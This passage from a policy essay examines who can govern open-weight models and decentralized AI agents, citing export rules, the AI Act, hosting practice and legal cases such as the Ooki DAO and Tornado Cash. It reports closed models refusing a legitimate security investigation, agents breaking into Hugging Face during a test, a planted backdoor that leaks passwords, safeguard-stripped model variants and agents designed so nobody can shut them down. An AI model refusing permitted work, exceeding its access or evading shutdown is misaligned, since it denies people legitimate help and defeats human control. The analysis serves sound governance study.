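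Strict rules could also favor the biggest cloud companies, which can afford large compliance departments, and push customers towards countries with looser checks. The United States addresses the second problem by making the supply of chips depend on the checks. § 744.24 can therefore influence a data center in Osaka or Frankfurt, even though the local government may require no such checks. This works as long as data center operators want American chips more than Chinese customers. Nvidia has argued that the United States will lose influence if the world's clouds come to depend on foreign-made chips. BIS tried to discourage that dependence in May 2025 by warning that using Huawei's AI chips "risks violating" US export rules, but an operator that has stopped buying from American suppliers has much less to fear from those rules.

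## Open-weight models: duties before release, at the host and after copying

A developer that keeps its weights private can cut off a dangerous user as quickly as a cloud company can. Anthropic, for example, banned and reported accounts that had used its Claude models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. If those people had run an open-weight model on their own machines, its developer would probably never have found out, and would have had no accounts to ban.

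The developer of an open-weight model has full control over it until release and very little afterwards. Other people then gain some control, but each controls only part of what happens.

### Who can still prevent harm

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, began offering its newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, through its own service on October 23, 2026, and published the weights on Hugging Face on November 4. During those twelve days, Moonshot could block requests, close accounts or call off the release. The table shows who can do what after publication.

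| Stage | Who has control | What they can still do | What is out of their reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | The developer | Test the model, remove dangerous training data, delay or cancel the release | Little |
| Storage | The host | Refuse an upload, add warnings, require registration, take a model down | Copies that people have already downloaded |
| Modification | Whoever changes the model | Keep the safeguards, test the new version, decide whether to publish it | The original and everyone else's versions |
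| Private use | The user, and the cloud company if the user rents chips | Restrict and monitor one copy, or switch it off | All other copies |

A carmaker that discovers faulty brakes can write to the registered owners and recall their cars. Moonshot has no such list of the people who hold its models. Clubic, a French technology site, notes that Hugging Face lets anyone download most of its models without an account. The Apertus download page does record who has accepted its acceptable-use policy, so the team could warn those users about a flaw. But it couldn't make them delete the file, and it couldn't warn anyone who got a copy from a friend or a file-sharing network. Even the companies that campaign for open weights concede in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) that the original developer loses control at release and that modified versions are hard to trace.

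People who have a model's weights can remove its safeguards. Developers train most models to refuse dangerous requests, but Peter Garraghan, who founded the AI security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has a version that no longer refuses. A developer deciding whether to publish weights should therefore consider what people could do with the model once its safeguards are removed.

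Size still gives some protection. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, and IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* puts the weights at about 5.6 TB, or 1.4 TB after heavy compression. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so it would take 18 of them just to hold the compressed file (1,400 ÷ 80 = 17.5). Most people who want to run their own copy will have to rent chips, so a cloud company could cut them off. However, 18 chips is far below the 758 H100s that exceed the limit in the November rule on remote access, and a cloud company would have no particular reason to examine such a small order. The larger Apertus model fits on one GPU, so it lacks even this protection.

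### Testing a model before its weights are out

Moonshot released the previous model, Kimi K3, in the same two steps. It opened the service on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. On July 23, two government testing bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

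One of their tests, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets towards a working attack on each of 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, an attack that lets the intruder run any program on the target, while the strongest models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

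The testers also ran K3 on a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone gives it access, although the simulated network had no staff or software trying to stop it.

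K3 was well behind the frontier, which looks fairly reassuring, but the gap is smaller for a criminal choosing a tool than the one the testers measured. They switched off the safeguards of the American closed models to measure their maximum capabilities, but the public can only use those models with the safeguards on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks during the tests, and its users would soon be able to remove them anyway. The criminal would therefore be comparing K3 with a closed model that often refuses.

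The results also came out only four days before Moonshot's self-imposed deadline, which would have left little time to fix a serious problem. Neither institute could stop a Chinese company from publishing its weights, so Moonshot alone decided what to do about the findings. A useful duty to test would have to specify how long before release the tests must finish and who can block the release if the model fails. The Apertus team could block its own release, but nobody outside the team could force it to.

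### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried to make K3.1 Pro itself worse at hacking. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company found that material about hacking had got into two later phases of training. One was the text the model reads after its initial training. The other was reinforcement learning, in which the model practices tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. Moonshot removed the material from both phases and kept the general programming exercises.

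Moonshot tested the effect of this removal by comparing K3.1 Pro with a similar version that kept the material. The internal test involved finding and exploiting software flaws in a controlled environment. The version with the material scored 90.5% and K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. K3.1 Pro's predecessor scored 33%, according to Constantin's (2026) *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

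One can make the effect sound large by counting failures, which doubled from 9.5% of the problems to 19%. But the comparison with the predecessor seems more important:

Gain over the predecessor without the removal: 90.5 − 33 = 57.5 points

Gain with the removal: 81 − 33 = 48 points

So the removal cancelled about a sixth of the improvement, and Moonshot still published a model that was far better at hacking than its predecessor. Scores on ExploitBench also rose, from the 32% that the two governments measured for K3 in July to the 74.7% that Moonshot reports for K3.1 Pro. The testers may have set up the benchmark differently, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 40 points.

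The modest effect has a few likely explanations. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, points out that the new model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training. It therefore kept whatever the base had learned about hacking. Hacking also overlaps heavily with ordinary programming, because someone who understands a large program well enough to repair it can often see how to break it. Moonshot wanted to keep the programming skill, which is most of what it sells.

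Removing data does have an advantage over training a model to refuse. A model that refuses still has the dangerous skill, so a user only has to remove the refusal. To restore a missing skill, a user has to collect suitable material and train the model on it, which would be expensive for a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The advantage would be greater if the developer excluded the data from the start of training, so that the base model never learned from it.

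Moonshot says it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". K3.1 Pro meets this standard, since GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91%. On Moonshot's own hacking test, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a model from another Chinese developer, scored 85.7%, so someone who found K3.1 Pro too limited might switch to that. But the standard allows open-weight models to become more dangerous whenever the frontier moves, so it amounts to a short delay. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models in general ability on December 3, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. The Decoder reports a British estimate that open models are four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025.

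A delay of a few months can still be useful, because defenders with access to the best closed models can use the time to find and repair flaws before attackers have an equally good tool without safeguards. The benefit depends on thousands of companies installing the repairs in time. The British institute warns that open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", and a delay doesn't remove that risk.

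### Moderation at the host

More than 18 million people use Hugging Face to share over 3 million models, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026), which announced Nvidia's agreement to buy the company. Any member can upload a model.

*Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) treats model hosts such as Hugging Face as platforms that, like YouTube or Facebook, have to decide what their users may publish. It opens with a case from 2022. Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher and YouTuber, trained an existing open model on more than 130 million posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board. He let the chatbot post on the board more than 30,000 times, then uploaded the model to Hugging Face, where visitors could download it or try it on the page. When a graduate student tested it with harmless tweets, it produced a racial slur and an antisemitic conspiracy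 theory.

Hugging Face had no content policy that covered the case. After three days its chief executive, Clément Delangue, criticized the experiment on the model's discussion page but offered to leave the model online if Kilcher added warnings and turned off the features that let people use it without technical skill. The staff later blocked access completely. One user complained that "a model is a tool", and this one could also have helped researchers train hate-speech detectors.

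The complaint points to the main difficulty for hosts. Gorwa and Veale argue that a model is both content and a tool. As content, it can contain things the law prohibits, because models sometimes memorize parts of their training data. As a tool, it can keep producing new material, so it can do more damage than any single image or video. A moderator can watch a video and decide whether it breaks the rules, but a model's file is just numbers, and the harm depends on what someone later asks the model to do. A host can run and test the model but can't see how people use their copies, which is roughly the opposite of a cloud company's problem.

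Hosts have developed several responses, including licences that forbid certain uses, restrictions on who can download a model, and automated checks. Gorwa and Veale studied these at Hugging Face, the software platform GitHub, and Civitai, a site for image-generating models. A licence gives the developer grounds to complain about misuse, but it is hard to enforce against someone who runs a copy in private. Delangue's proposal to turn off the easy features would not have stopped a skilled programmer, but it would have stopped many of the people who came from Kilcher's video to play with the model.

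Little has been measured about how well any of this works. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face, roughly one in 375, under a common search term for versions with their refusals removed. This suggests that Hugging Face doesn't take a model down just for lacking safeguards. There are reasons to tolerate such models. Researchers study them, and security staff often need answers that a cautious model won't give. When Hugging Face investigated a break-in at its own servers, closed models refused to help because the work looked like an attack, so it used an open-weight model. The count doesn't include how often people download these models, what they do with them, or how many others Hugging Face has removed. A modest first duty for hosts would be to publish download and removal figures for models that they or others have flagged as dangerous.

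Hosts could also restrict who can upload, by reserving publication for verified members or checking developers' profiles before giving them access to certain features. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of public policy, accepts that the platform is necessarily permissive and fears that repeated attacks will force open platforms to become less open. Clubic notes that such restrictions would make it harder for independent researchers and hobbyists to take part. Verification would make uploaders more accountable, which should deter some from publishing malicious files, but it would do little about a company like Moonshot, which publishes powerful models under its own name.

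### What EU law requires

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has placed duties on companies that put general-purpose AI models on the EU market, wherever the companies are based. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. Developers must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Article 53 exempts open-source developers from the first two duties, on the reasoning that anyone can examine an open model, but they must still have the copyright policy and publish the summary.

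The exemption does not cover models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer of such a model, whether or not its weights are open, must run tests that include attacks on the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

Moonshot's licence for K3.1 Pro lets people use, modify and redistribute the model, subject to two conditions described in Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. A company that offers the model to others as a service and earns more than $20 million a year needs a separate agreement with Moonshot, and very large products must display the model's name. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 count a licence as open-source only if it has no such commercial restrictions, so Moonshot probably can't claim the exemption.

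The systemic-risk duties probably apply too. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each active parameter and each *token*, a word or piece of a word in the training data. K3.1 Pro has about 104 billion parameters active at a time, so the number of tokens that would bring it to the threshold is:

10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 104 billion) ≈ 16 trillion tokens

Developers have trained several leading open-weight models on more than that.

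The Act is much weaker once others modify a model. Under the same guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that, so the person who removes them has no duties under these provisions, although other laws still punish what people do with the result. The threshold is sensible for a small company that adapts a model to read invoices, but it applies regardless of what a modification does.

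Hosts are also mostly free of safety duties. Gorwa and Veale, writing before the AI Act was final, thought that neither platform law nor AI law properly covered model marketplaces. Their criticism still seems largely right, because the final Act puts its duties for general-purpose models on developers.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security standards for products that contain software, creates a category called the *open-source software steward*. A steward is an organization, other than the manufacturer, that gives lasting support to open-source software meant for commercial use. A foundation that maintains a popular program for running AI models could be one. Stewards must have a written security policy and a way of handling flaws, and must cooperate with the authorities, but the authorities can't fine them. As enacted, the article on stewards applies from December 11, 2027.

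The category is a useful precedent because it gives a light duty to an organization that has some influence over a product but doesn't sell it, but it doesn't fit hosts very well. Under the Act's preamble, merely hosting software in an open repository does not count as putting it on the market, and it isn't clear that a bare file of weights counts as software. The Act also deals with flaws that let attackers into a product, and a model that helps someone attack a hospital may have no such flaw.

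The United States has no comparable duties. The export control on model weights that it dropped in November 2026 covered only weights that developers kept private, so it would not have applied to open-weight models. China may go further. The Indian Express reports that in October it proposed to ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and to restrict exports of AI tools that help find software flaws. If officials treated publishing weights online as an export, the draft could limit their release, and Moonshot's removal of hacking material would look like a sensible precaution.

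### The July 2026 letter and its critics

Companies that favor open weights set out their case in a letter of July 24, 2026, organized by Microsoft. It began with about two dozen signatories, including Nvidia, Meta and IBM, according to CNA's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models*. By August 2 it had 235, including OpenAI, according to Willison (2026), *Open letters about AI development*. The signatories had reason to worry about new restrictions, because the Trump administration was weighing sanctions on Chinese developers of open models and members of Congress had proposed a "kill switch" for AI models. This would be hard to build into open weights, since users could remove it from their own copies.

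The letter argues that open models make AI cheaper, let customers avoid dependence on one supplier, and help protect everyone. Attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar strength. Outsiders can study an open model and find its weaknesses, whereas a closed model can fail in ways that nobody outside the company notices. If everyone relies on a few closed models, each becomes a single point of failure.

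Hugging Face's experience with its own break-in supports the argument about defenders, but the argument is weaker as a general rule. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied a few days later that open weights might just as well help attackers more than defenders. He was most worried about biology, where a capable model might quickly help someone make a dangerous virus, while developing and distributing a vaccine would take years even if everything went well. In software, a company can repair a flaw within days of learning about it. K3.1 Pro scored 80.6% on BioMysteryBench, a biology test, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 with 81.9%. Being good at biology doesn't mean that a model can help make a weapon, but developers have to test for this separately. Having less hacking material doesn't make a model safer in biology.

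The letter also calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". This approach is reasonable for products that a company can withdraw, but it works badly for weights, because by the time someone has demonstrated the harm, the model that caused it is on thousands of computers. The letter should address this problem but doesn't. It also doesn't commit its signatories to anything, although many of them develop or host open models and could have promised to test before release.

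Amodei would require safety tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and exempt weaker models such as those from universities and startups. He does not want a ban on open-weight models. He argues that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would do nothing about attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. The testing requirement would work only if other countries, including China, took part. Otherwise an American developer might hold back a model that failed the tests while a Chinese developer published a similar one.

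Both sides have money at stake, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells chips to people who run open ones. But they disagree less than the tone of the debate suggests, because the letter also favors rigorous evaluation. They mainly disagree about what should happen when an open model does badly in evaluation. Amodei's proposal makes sense only if someone can then delay or stop the release, and the letter warns against "premature restrictions". Because a release is permanent, the case for letting someone block it in advance seems stronger for open weights than for closed ones, at least for the few models near the frontier.

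Others see greater risks elsewhere. The programmer who writes as antirez believes that AI may soon be very dangerous but considers open weights the mildest of the risks. He expects the first serious accident to happen inside a leading company while it tests a new model, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. He may well be right about the first accident, but that is a reason to place duties on closed developers too, and releasing weights would still be irreversible. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worries more about government. It argues that open models make it harder for a government to control what people can find out, and that restrictions would hand the market to foreign competitors. A narrow testing rule with a high threshold would address much of this concern, because it would not apply to nearly all of Hugging Face's three million models.

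Limits on release would also have to deal with *distillation*, training one model on the outputs of another. The US government's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of using the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable model to improve K3. If so, some of a closed model's abilities ended up in open weights without its developer deciding to release them. The letter defends distillation as a normal technique but accepts that the law should deal with unlawful copying, and Amodei wants a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. A developer of closed models that watches for mass copying therefore also helps limit which abilities appear in open models.

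### Whether duties on users protect anyone else

Microsoft and Nvidia, which both signed the letter, have since published joint guidance for organizations that run open-weight models. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* summarizes it. Open-weight models often arrive without the filters and monitoring that developers often operate for closed models, so whoever runs an open-weight model has to supply them.

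The guidance tells organizations to first check where the model came from. Someone may have altered it before it reached them, and modifying or compressing a model can weaken its safeguards without reducing its performance. A *cryptographic signature*, a code that only the developer could have produced for that exact file, shows whether the file is the original. The organization should then filter the model's inputs and outputs, limit who can use it and how often, keep people involved in important decisions, and watch for newly discovered flaws.

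Suppose a bank uses an open-weight model to answer customers' questions, and the model reveals one customer's balance to another. The bank was best placed to prevent this because it chose the model, connected it to the accounts and could have filtered the answers. It is also regulated and easy to find. Here, a duty on the user protects outsiders quite well, and probably better than a duty on Moonshot, which doesn't know the bank is using its model.

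A duty on users works less well for a dental practice with no security staff. Even a large company may be unable to detect a model that someone has tampered with. Researchers at the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented GPU to plant a hidden behavior in a small open model. When triggered, the model handed over a project's passwords. The researchers concluded that almost nothing companies run today would detect it. Users can check a signature only if the developer signed the file and the host passed the signature on. The users' duty therefore depends on duties for developers and hosts, and a law that placed it on users alone would require some of them to do something they can't.

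Neither case involves a user who wants to cause harm. The attacker in the earlier hospital example already had a duty not to attack hospitals, and adding a duty to filter the model's outputs would have made no difference. The hospital never chose the model and has no contract with anyone who distributed it. It can sue the attacker if the police find them. Amodei's point about bans applies equally to guidance, because the people who follow guidance mostly pose no threat to the hospital.

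Moving duties to users thus protects outsiders from accidents but does little to protect them from deliberate attacks. The best opportunities to prevent attacks come when the developer decides whether to release a model and, for models as big as K3.1 Pro, when a cloud company decides whether to supply the chips. Companies such as Fireworks, which run open models for paying customers, could also help by monitoring requests and closing accounts, much as Anthropic does. Moonshot already requires the larger of these companies to sign an agreement before they offer K3.1 Pro. The reported terms concern only revenue and credit, but Moonshot could make monitoring a condition too.

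## Networks that no one operates

A company like Fireworks can agree to monitor its users, and Moonshot can hold it to that agreement. Some AI systems seem to have no operator who could make such an agreement. People can pass weights directly to one another, pool their computers to train a model, or start an *AI agent* (a program that uses a model to act on its own) on machines around the world and give up the ability to stop it. But these systems all depend on people who write the software, join the network, pay for it or connect it to other services. These people can have duties even if nobody controls the whole system.

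### Weights passed between users

In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers only. About a week later, somebody posted a link on 4chan that let anyone download them through BitTorrent, a system in which users download files from one another's computers. Meta could ask websites to remove copies they hosted, but no website hosted the files shared through BitTorrent.

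BitTorrent cuts a file into small pieces. The compressed Apertus model, at 49 GiB, would make 12,544 pieces of 4 MiB each. A new participant's software finds others through a directory that the participants store jointly, downloads different pieces from many of them at once, and passes on the pieces it already has. It checks each piece against a published fingerprint and rejects any that have been altered. The model stays available as long as the participants have every piece between them.

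Somebody still had to share the first copy, and everyone who keeps sharing it chooses to leave the program running. Each of them could easily fulfill a duty to stop sharing a dangerous model, but to enforce it, police would have to find thousands of people in many countries. The people who run websites that list the links are easier to find. In 2009 a Swedish court convicted four men behind one such site, The Pirate Bay, but the site kept running after the trial. Prevention works better at the start, when a developer decides whether to publish the weights or how well to guard them.

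### Training on pooled machines

Sharing a finished model is much easier than training one together. During training, the machines have to keep exchanging updates to the weights, and home internet connections are slow. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out how slow, using a model with 671 billion parameters, 32 bits per parameter and a typical upload speed of 60 million bits per second. Each update has to travel in both directions:

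2 × 671 billion × 32 ÷ 60 million ≈ 716,000 seconds, or about 8 days

Training such a model takes about 235,000 updates, so the exchanges alone would take around 5,000 years.

A method called DiLoCo makes this more practical by having the machines exchange data less often. Each machine trains its own copy of the model on up to 500 batches of data before combining its changes with those from the other machines. That would reduce the 5,000 years to about ten, and sending 4 bits per parameter instead of 32 would reduce it to a little over one. The resulting model is somewhat worse, and the gap grows with the number of machines. Epoch AI estimates that 10,000 machines might need six times as much computation as a single data center to train an equally good model.

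The largest published run of this type is Covenant-72B, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026). The model has 72.7 billion parameters and took 4.8 × 10²³ operations to train, about 1/20 of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and 1/200 of the threshold in Biden's order. The paper predicts that runs with roughly 100 times as much computation, enough to pass the EU's threshold, would be feasible, though nobody has shown how well the method works at that scale.

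In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest pooled training runs used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier runs. Pooled runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for frontier models, but Epoch AI doubts that they will catch up this decade because the organizers would need to attract an enormous number of machines. Folding@home, which simulates proteins, is the largest volunteer computing project so far. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that it had 280,000 GPUs at its peak. If it had trained a model at its peak speed for 100 days, it would have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twice the EU's threshold. Bitcoin's network is larger, with about $30 billion of equipment, but it pays its participants.

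So pooled training is a bigger problem for rules with fixed thresholds than for efforts to watch the most advanced developers. Pooled runs also still have developers. Prime Intellect, Nous Research, Pluralis and Covenant AI are organizations whose staff choose the training data, write the software that contributors install and decide when to start. A law could require them to test their models, just as it could require Moonshot to. A company that spreads a training run over its own data centers is even easier to identify, since it owns all the machines.

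The contributors have less control, but unlike the world's chip owners, they aren't strangers. Volunteers who join because they want an open model knowingly share a goal, so they are probably a coalition in Collins's terms, though people who join for the pay may not be. Any contributor who learns that the project is building a hacking tool can leave, but one departure among thousands would hardly slow it.

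Contributors could have much more influence under a design in *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026), which lets participants train and run a model together without anyone assembling the full weights. If it works as intended, nobody can take a copy and remove its safeguards. Contributors would also be able to stop the model if enough of them withdrew, which users of an open-weight model cannot do.

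### Agents that nobody can switch off

*Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) describes a more deliberate attempt to do without an operator, using agents that run on three technologies. The first is a *blockchain*, a public record that thousands of independent computers maintain together. It can store *smart contracts*, programs that run automatically and that nobody can change unless their authors allowed for it. The second is a marketplace where strangers rent out their hardware for digital tokens. The third is the sealed hardware used in confidential computing.

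Suppose a developer builds an agent that trades digital currencies and runs it inside sealed hardware on a rented machine. The agent generates the secret key to its own wallet there, and nobody else ever sees the key. It pays its rent from the wallet and can move to another machine if the first one fails. If the developer keeps no password or off switch, nobody can log in and stop it.

Hu and Rong rank such systems by *infrastructural hardness*, meaning how strongly the underlying technology resists unilateral intervention, termination or collapse. An agent on an ordinary cloud has low hardness, however clever it is, because the cloud company can close its account. Hardness increases if the agent runs on many independent machines, has sole control of its keys and money, and uses code that nobody can change.

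Spore.fun ranks near the top. It is a platform whose agents issue their own tokens to raise money and can create new agents. According to Hu and Rong, even the developers can't shut these agents down or get at their keys. Truth Terminal, an agent made by the researcher Andy Ayrey, ranks lower. It persuaded the investor Marc Andreessen to give it $50,000 in Bitcoin, and a token that its supporters launched was briefly worth $1 billion. But it reached the public through an account on Twitter (now X), which the company could have suspended. Freysa, an agent that guarded a pool of prize money, was beyond human control in only one respect, which was that people could try to talk it into paying out but couldn't overrule it.

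The ranking is a matter of judgment, since Hu and Rong give no formula for combining the sources of hardness. It is still useful because it directs attention to whatever an agent can't do without, which for Truth Terminal was one company.

Hu and Rong then ask who is accountable at each of six layers, and they find that people at every layer have a reason to hold someone else responsible. They say accountability "systematically evaporates" across the layers. The table gives these reasons and adds what the people at each layer could still do about a dangerous agent.

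| Layer | Why its operators don't answer for the agent | What they could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Cables | They carry all traffic without regard to content | Little that would affect only one agent |
| Internet routing | They see addresses but not encrypted content | Block known addresses |
| Blockchain | They process every valid transaction | Leave out some transactions, or agree to change the rules |
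| Hardware marketplace | Machine owners can't see into sealed jobs | Refuse sealed jobs, or unplug the machine |
| Sealed hardware | The manufacturer has no way in | Stop vouching for chips with known flaws |
| The agent | It is not a legal person | Nothing that a court could order |

Hu and Rong's argument is strongest on what the owner can know. Someone who rents out a sealed machine can't be expected to notice that it is attacking a hospital. But if the police tell them, they can shut it down without looking inside. There are good reasons to offer sealed machines, such as protecting medical records, so offering them shouldn't be an offense. But owners who offer them have chosen not to be able to see such problems, which makes a duty to respond to warnings more important.

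If one owner refuses, the agent may just move to another machine, as the attacker in the earlier example could try another cloud company. But a group may still be able to stop a system that no one can stop unilaterally. In 2016 a thief took about 3.6 million units of the currency ether from an investment fund called The DAO by exploiting a flaw in a smart contract that nobody could change. Most participants in Ethereum, the blockchain on which the fund ran, agreed to install new software that returned the money, while a minority refused and kept the old version running. The rescue took weeks, so it would be a poor way to stop an attack in progress, and it has remained exceptional. Still, it shows that participants can act together when enough is at stake. Hu and Rong also consider collective action a possible form of governance.

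### Ships as defendants

Courts have long dealt with cases where the responsible person is hard to find. A ship's owner may be on another continent, so maritime law lets a creditor sue the ship itself. A repair yard with an unpaid bill can have a US marshal seize the ship in port. The owner can get it back by posting a bond, but otherwise the court can sell it and pay the yard from the proceeds.

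The ship can even be punished for a crime its owners knew nothing about. In 1844 the US Supreme Court upheld the forfeiture of the *Malek Adhel*, whose captain had attacked other vessels. The owners were innocent and kept their cargo.

People bear the cost in these cases, even though the language makes it sound as if the ship had broken a duty. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023), which mainly concerns a different kind of defendant, discusses a 2010 case against a boat called *Eagle's Rest*. In its complaint, the lender had warned that the borrower might owe whatever the sale of the boat didn't cover. The lender then tried to skip the sale and collect the whole debt from the borrower, but the court refused because the lender hadn't warned of this in the complaint.

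Suing a thing works when it is valuable, exists in one place and belongs to someone who wants it back. A weights file on BitTorrent meets none of these conditions. A court could seize a machine that was running a harmful agent, but the person who rented it out would bear the loss. That risk might make such people more careful about their customers, as the risk of forfeiture presumably did for shipowners. But seizure would be hard to justify if that person had no way of knowing what the machine was doing and would have unplugged it if asked.

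### The Ooki DAO

A different defendant, the Ooki DAO, was a *decentralized autonomous organization* (DAO), a group whose members coordinate through smart contracts, usually by voting with tokens. An ordinary company, bZeroX, originally ran software for betting on digital currency prices with borrowed money. In August 2021 the company handed control to the DAO. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator of such trading, alleged that the founders did this to escape regulation, and sued the DAO in 2022.

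The DAO had no office, so the CFTC delivered the lawsuit through the help chat box on the DAO's website and posted a notice in its online forum (Baker McKenzie, *Service of Process on a DAO*, 2022). Judge William Orrick (2022) also ordered the CFTC to serve the founders, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, as holders of the DAO's tokens. Outside groups that supported the DAO argued that it was a technology, not an entity anyone could sue. According to National Law Review, the judge answered that token holders controlled the software through its administrative keys and that the CFTC was trying to regulate their actions.

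Nobody appeared in court for the DAO. In June 2023 Orrick ruled that it was an unincorporated association, and therefore a "person" under the law on commodity trading. He fined it $643,542, or $214,514 for each of three violations. One violation involved failing to carry out know-your-customer checks, the same kind of duty that governments now want cloud companies to have.

It is less clear who would pay. The DAO had a treasury but no officer whom the court could order to pay from it. After the judgment, the CFTC (2023) noted that one of its earlier orders had found the founders liable, as members, for debts arising from the DAO's violations. The founders and bZeroX had already agreed to a $250,000 penalty of their own. The court's order to shut down the website also covered the companies that provided web hosting and domain names. Orrick thought this might be the only way to give his ban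 on further violations any effect. The court could count on conventional companies to obey even if the DAO did not.

The Ooki DAO judgment is weak evidence that courts can assign duties to groups that can't make decisions. The DAO's members could vote to update the code, suspend trading or pay out funds, so it was probably a group agent, though one without a manager. The judgment doesn't show that courts can assign duties to people who merely share a file.

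### Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash is a *mixer*, a service that hides where digital money came from. A user deposits, say, 100 ether in a shared pool, receives a password, and later uses it to withdraw 100 ether to a different address. If thousands of people do this, an observer can't tell which withdrawal belongs to which deposit. Anyone can use the pools, including North Korean hackers with stolen money. In August 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, which prohibited Americans from dealing with it.

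By then the developers could no longer change the pools, because in 2020 they had held a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants that permanently removed everyone's control over at least twenty smart contracts. Six users challenged the sanctions, including Tyler Almeida, who had used Tornado Cash to donate to Ukraine without attracting Russian hackers.

A US appeals court sided with the users in November 2024. The sanctions law lets the government block "property", and Judge Don Willett (2024), in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, reasoned that property must be something a person can own. Nobody can alter the pools or keep anyone from using them, so nobody owns them. Willett added that the sanctions hadn't stopped the North Korean hackers from withdrawing their money. The court didn't need to decide whether Tornado Cash was a "person". Developers could still disconnect the changeable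 contracts. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* suggests that the reasoning wouldn't protect the many DAOs that retain some control over their networks.

Asianet Newsable's *The Tornado Cash Trial Is Not Over Yet* reports that the Treasury lifted the sanctions in 2025. While they were in force, the code kept running, and those who obeyed were mostly people who cared about the law. Many of the businesses that assemble Ethereum's blocks complied by leaving out Tornado Cash transactions, but others included them, so the transactions still went through, more slowly. Hu and Rong think validators, the participants who confirm transactions, would break the blockchain's rules by refusing some of them, but this episode suggests that participants have more discretion.

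The law has been harder on Tornado Cash's developers than on its code. In May 2024 a Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev to 64 months in prison for money laundering and ordered the seizure of a Porsche and €1.9 million in digital currency, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court*. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted another founder, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York said the business had moved more than $1 billion in criminal proceeds. The jury couldn't agree on the more serious charges of money laundering and evading sanctions.

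Storm asked the judge to acquit him. At a hearing in April 2026, the judge asked whether merely creating Tornado Cash had been a crime. The prosecutor said no, but suggested that maintaining it could be. Prosecutors argued that Storm had kept updating the service and collected millions in fees while knowing that sanctioned hackers used it. His lawyers replied that knowing about misuse doesn't prove criminal intent. Protos' *Judge can't decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted* reports that prosecutors had asked for an October retrial on the two undecided charges.

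The appeals court's ruling and Storm's conviction are compatible because a developer can lose control of one part of a system and still be responsible for the others. Nobody could change the pools after 2020, but the developers went on to build optional services around them, such as a register of middlemen who made withdrawals harder to trace.

### Whether legal personality would fill the gap

According to Hu and Rong, part of the problem is that an AI agent isn't a legal person, so nobody can sue it or hold it liable. One possible response is to grant it legal personhood. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, which would be responsible for repairing the damage they cause. The Commission did not take this up.

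Suppose the trading agent from the earlier example is a legal person with $200,000 in its wallet. It breaks into a hospital's systems and causes $5 million in damage. The hospital can now sue the agent, but nobody has to come to court to defend it. If the hospital wins, the court can't open the wallet, because the only key is inside the sealed hardware. Even if the court could get the key, the hospital would recover only 4% of its loss.

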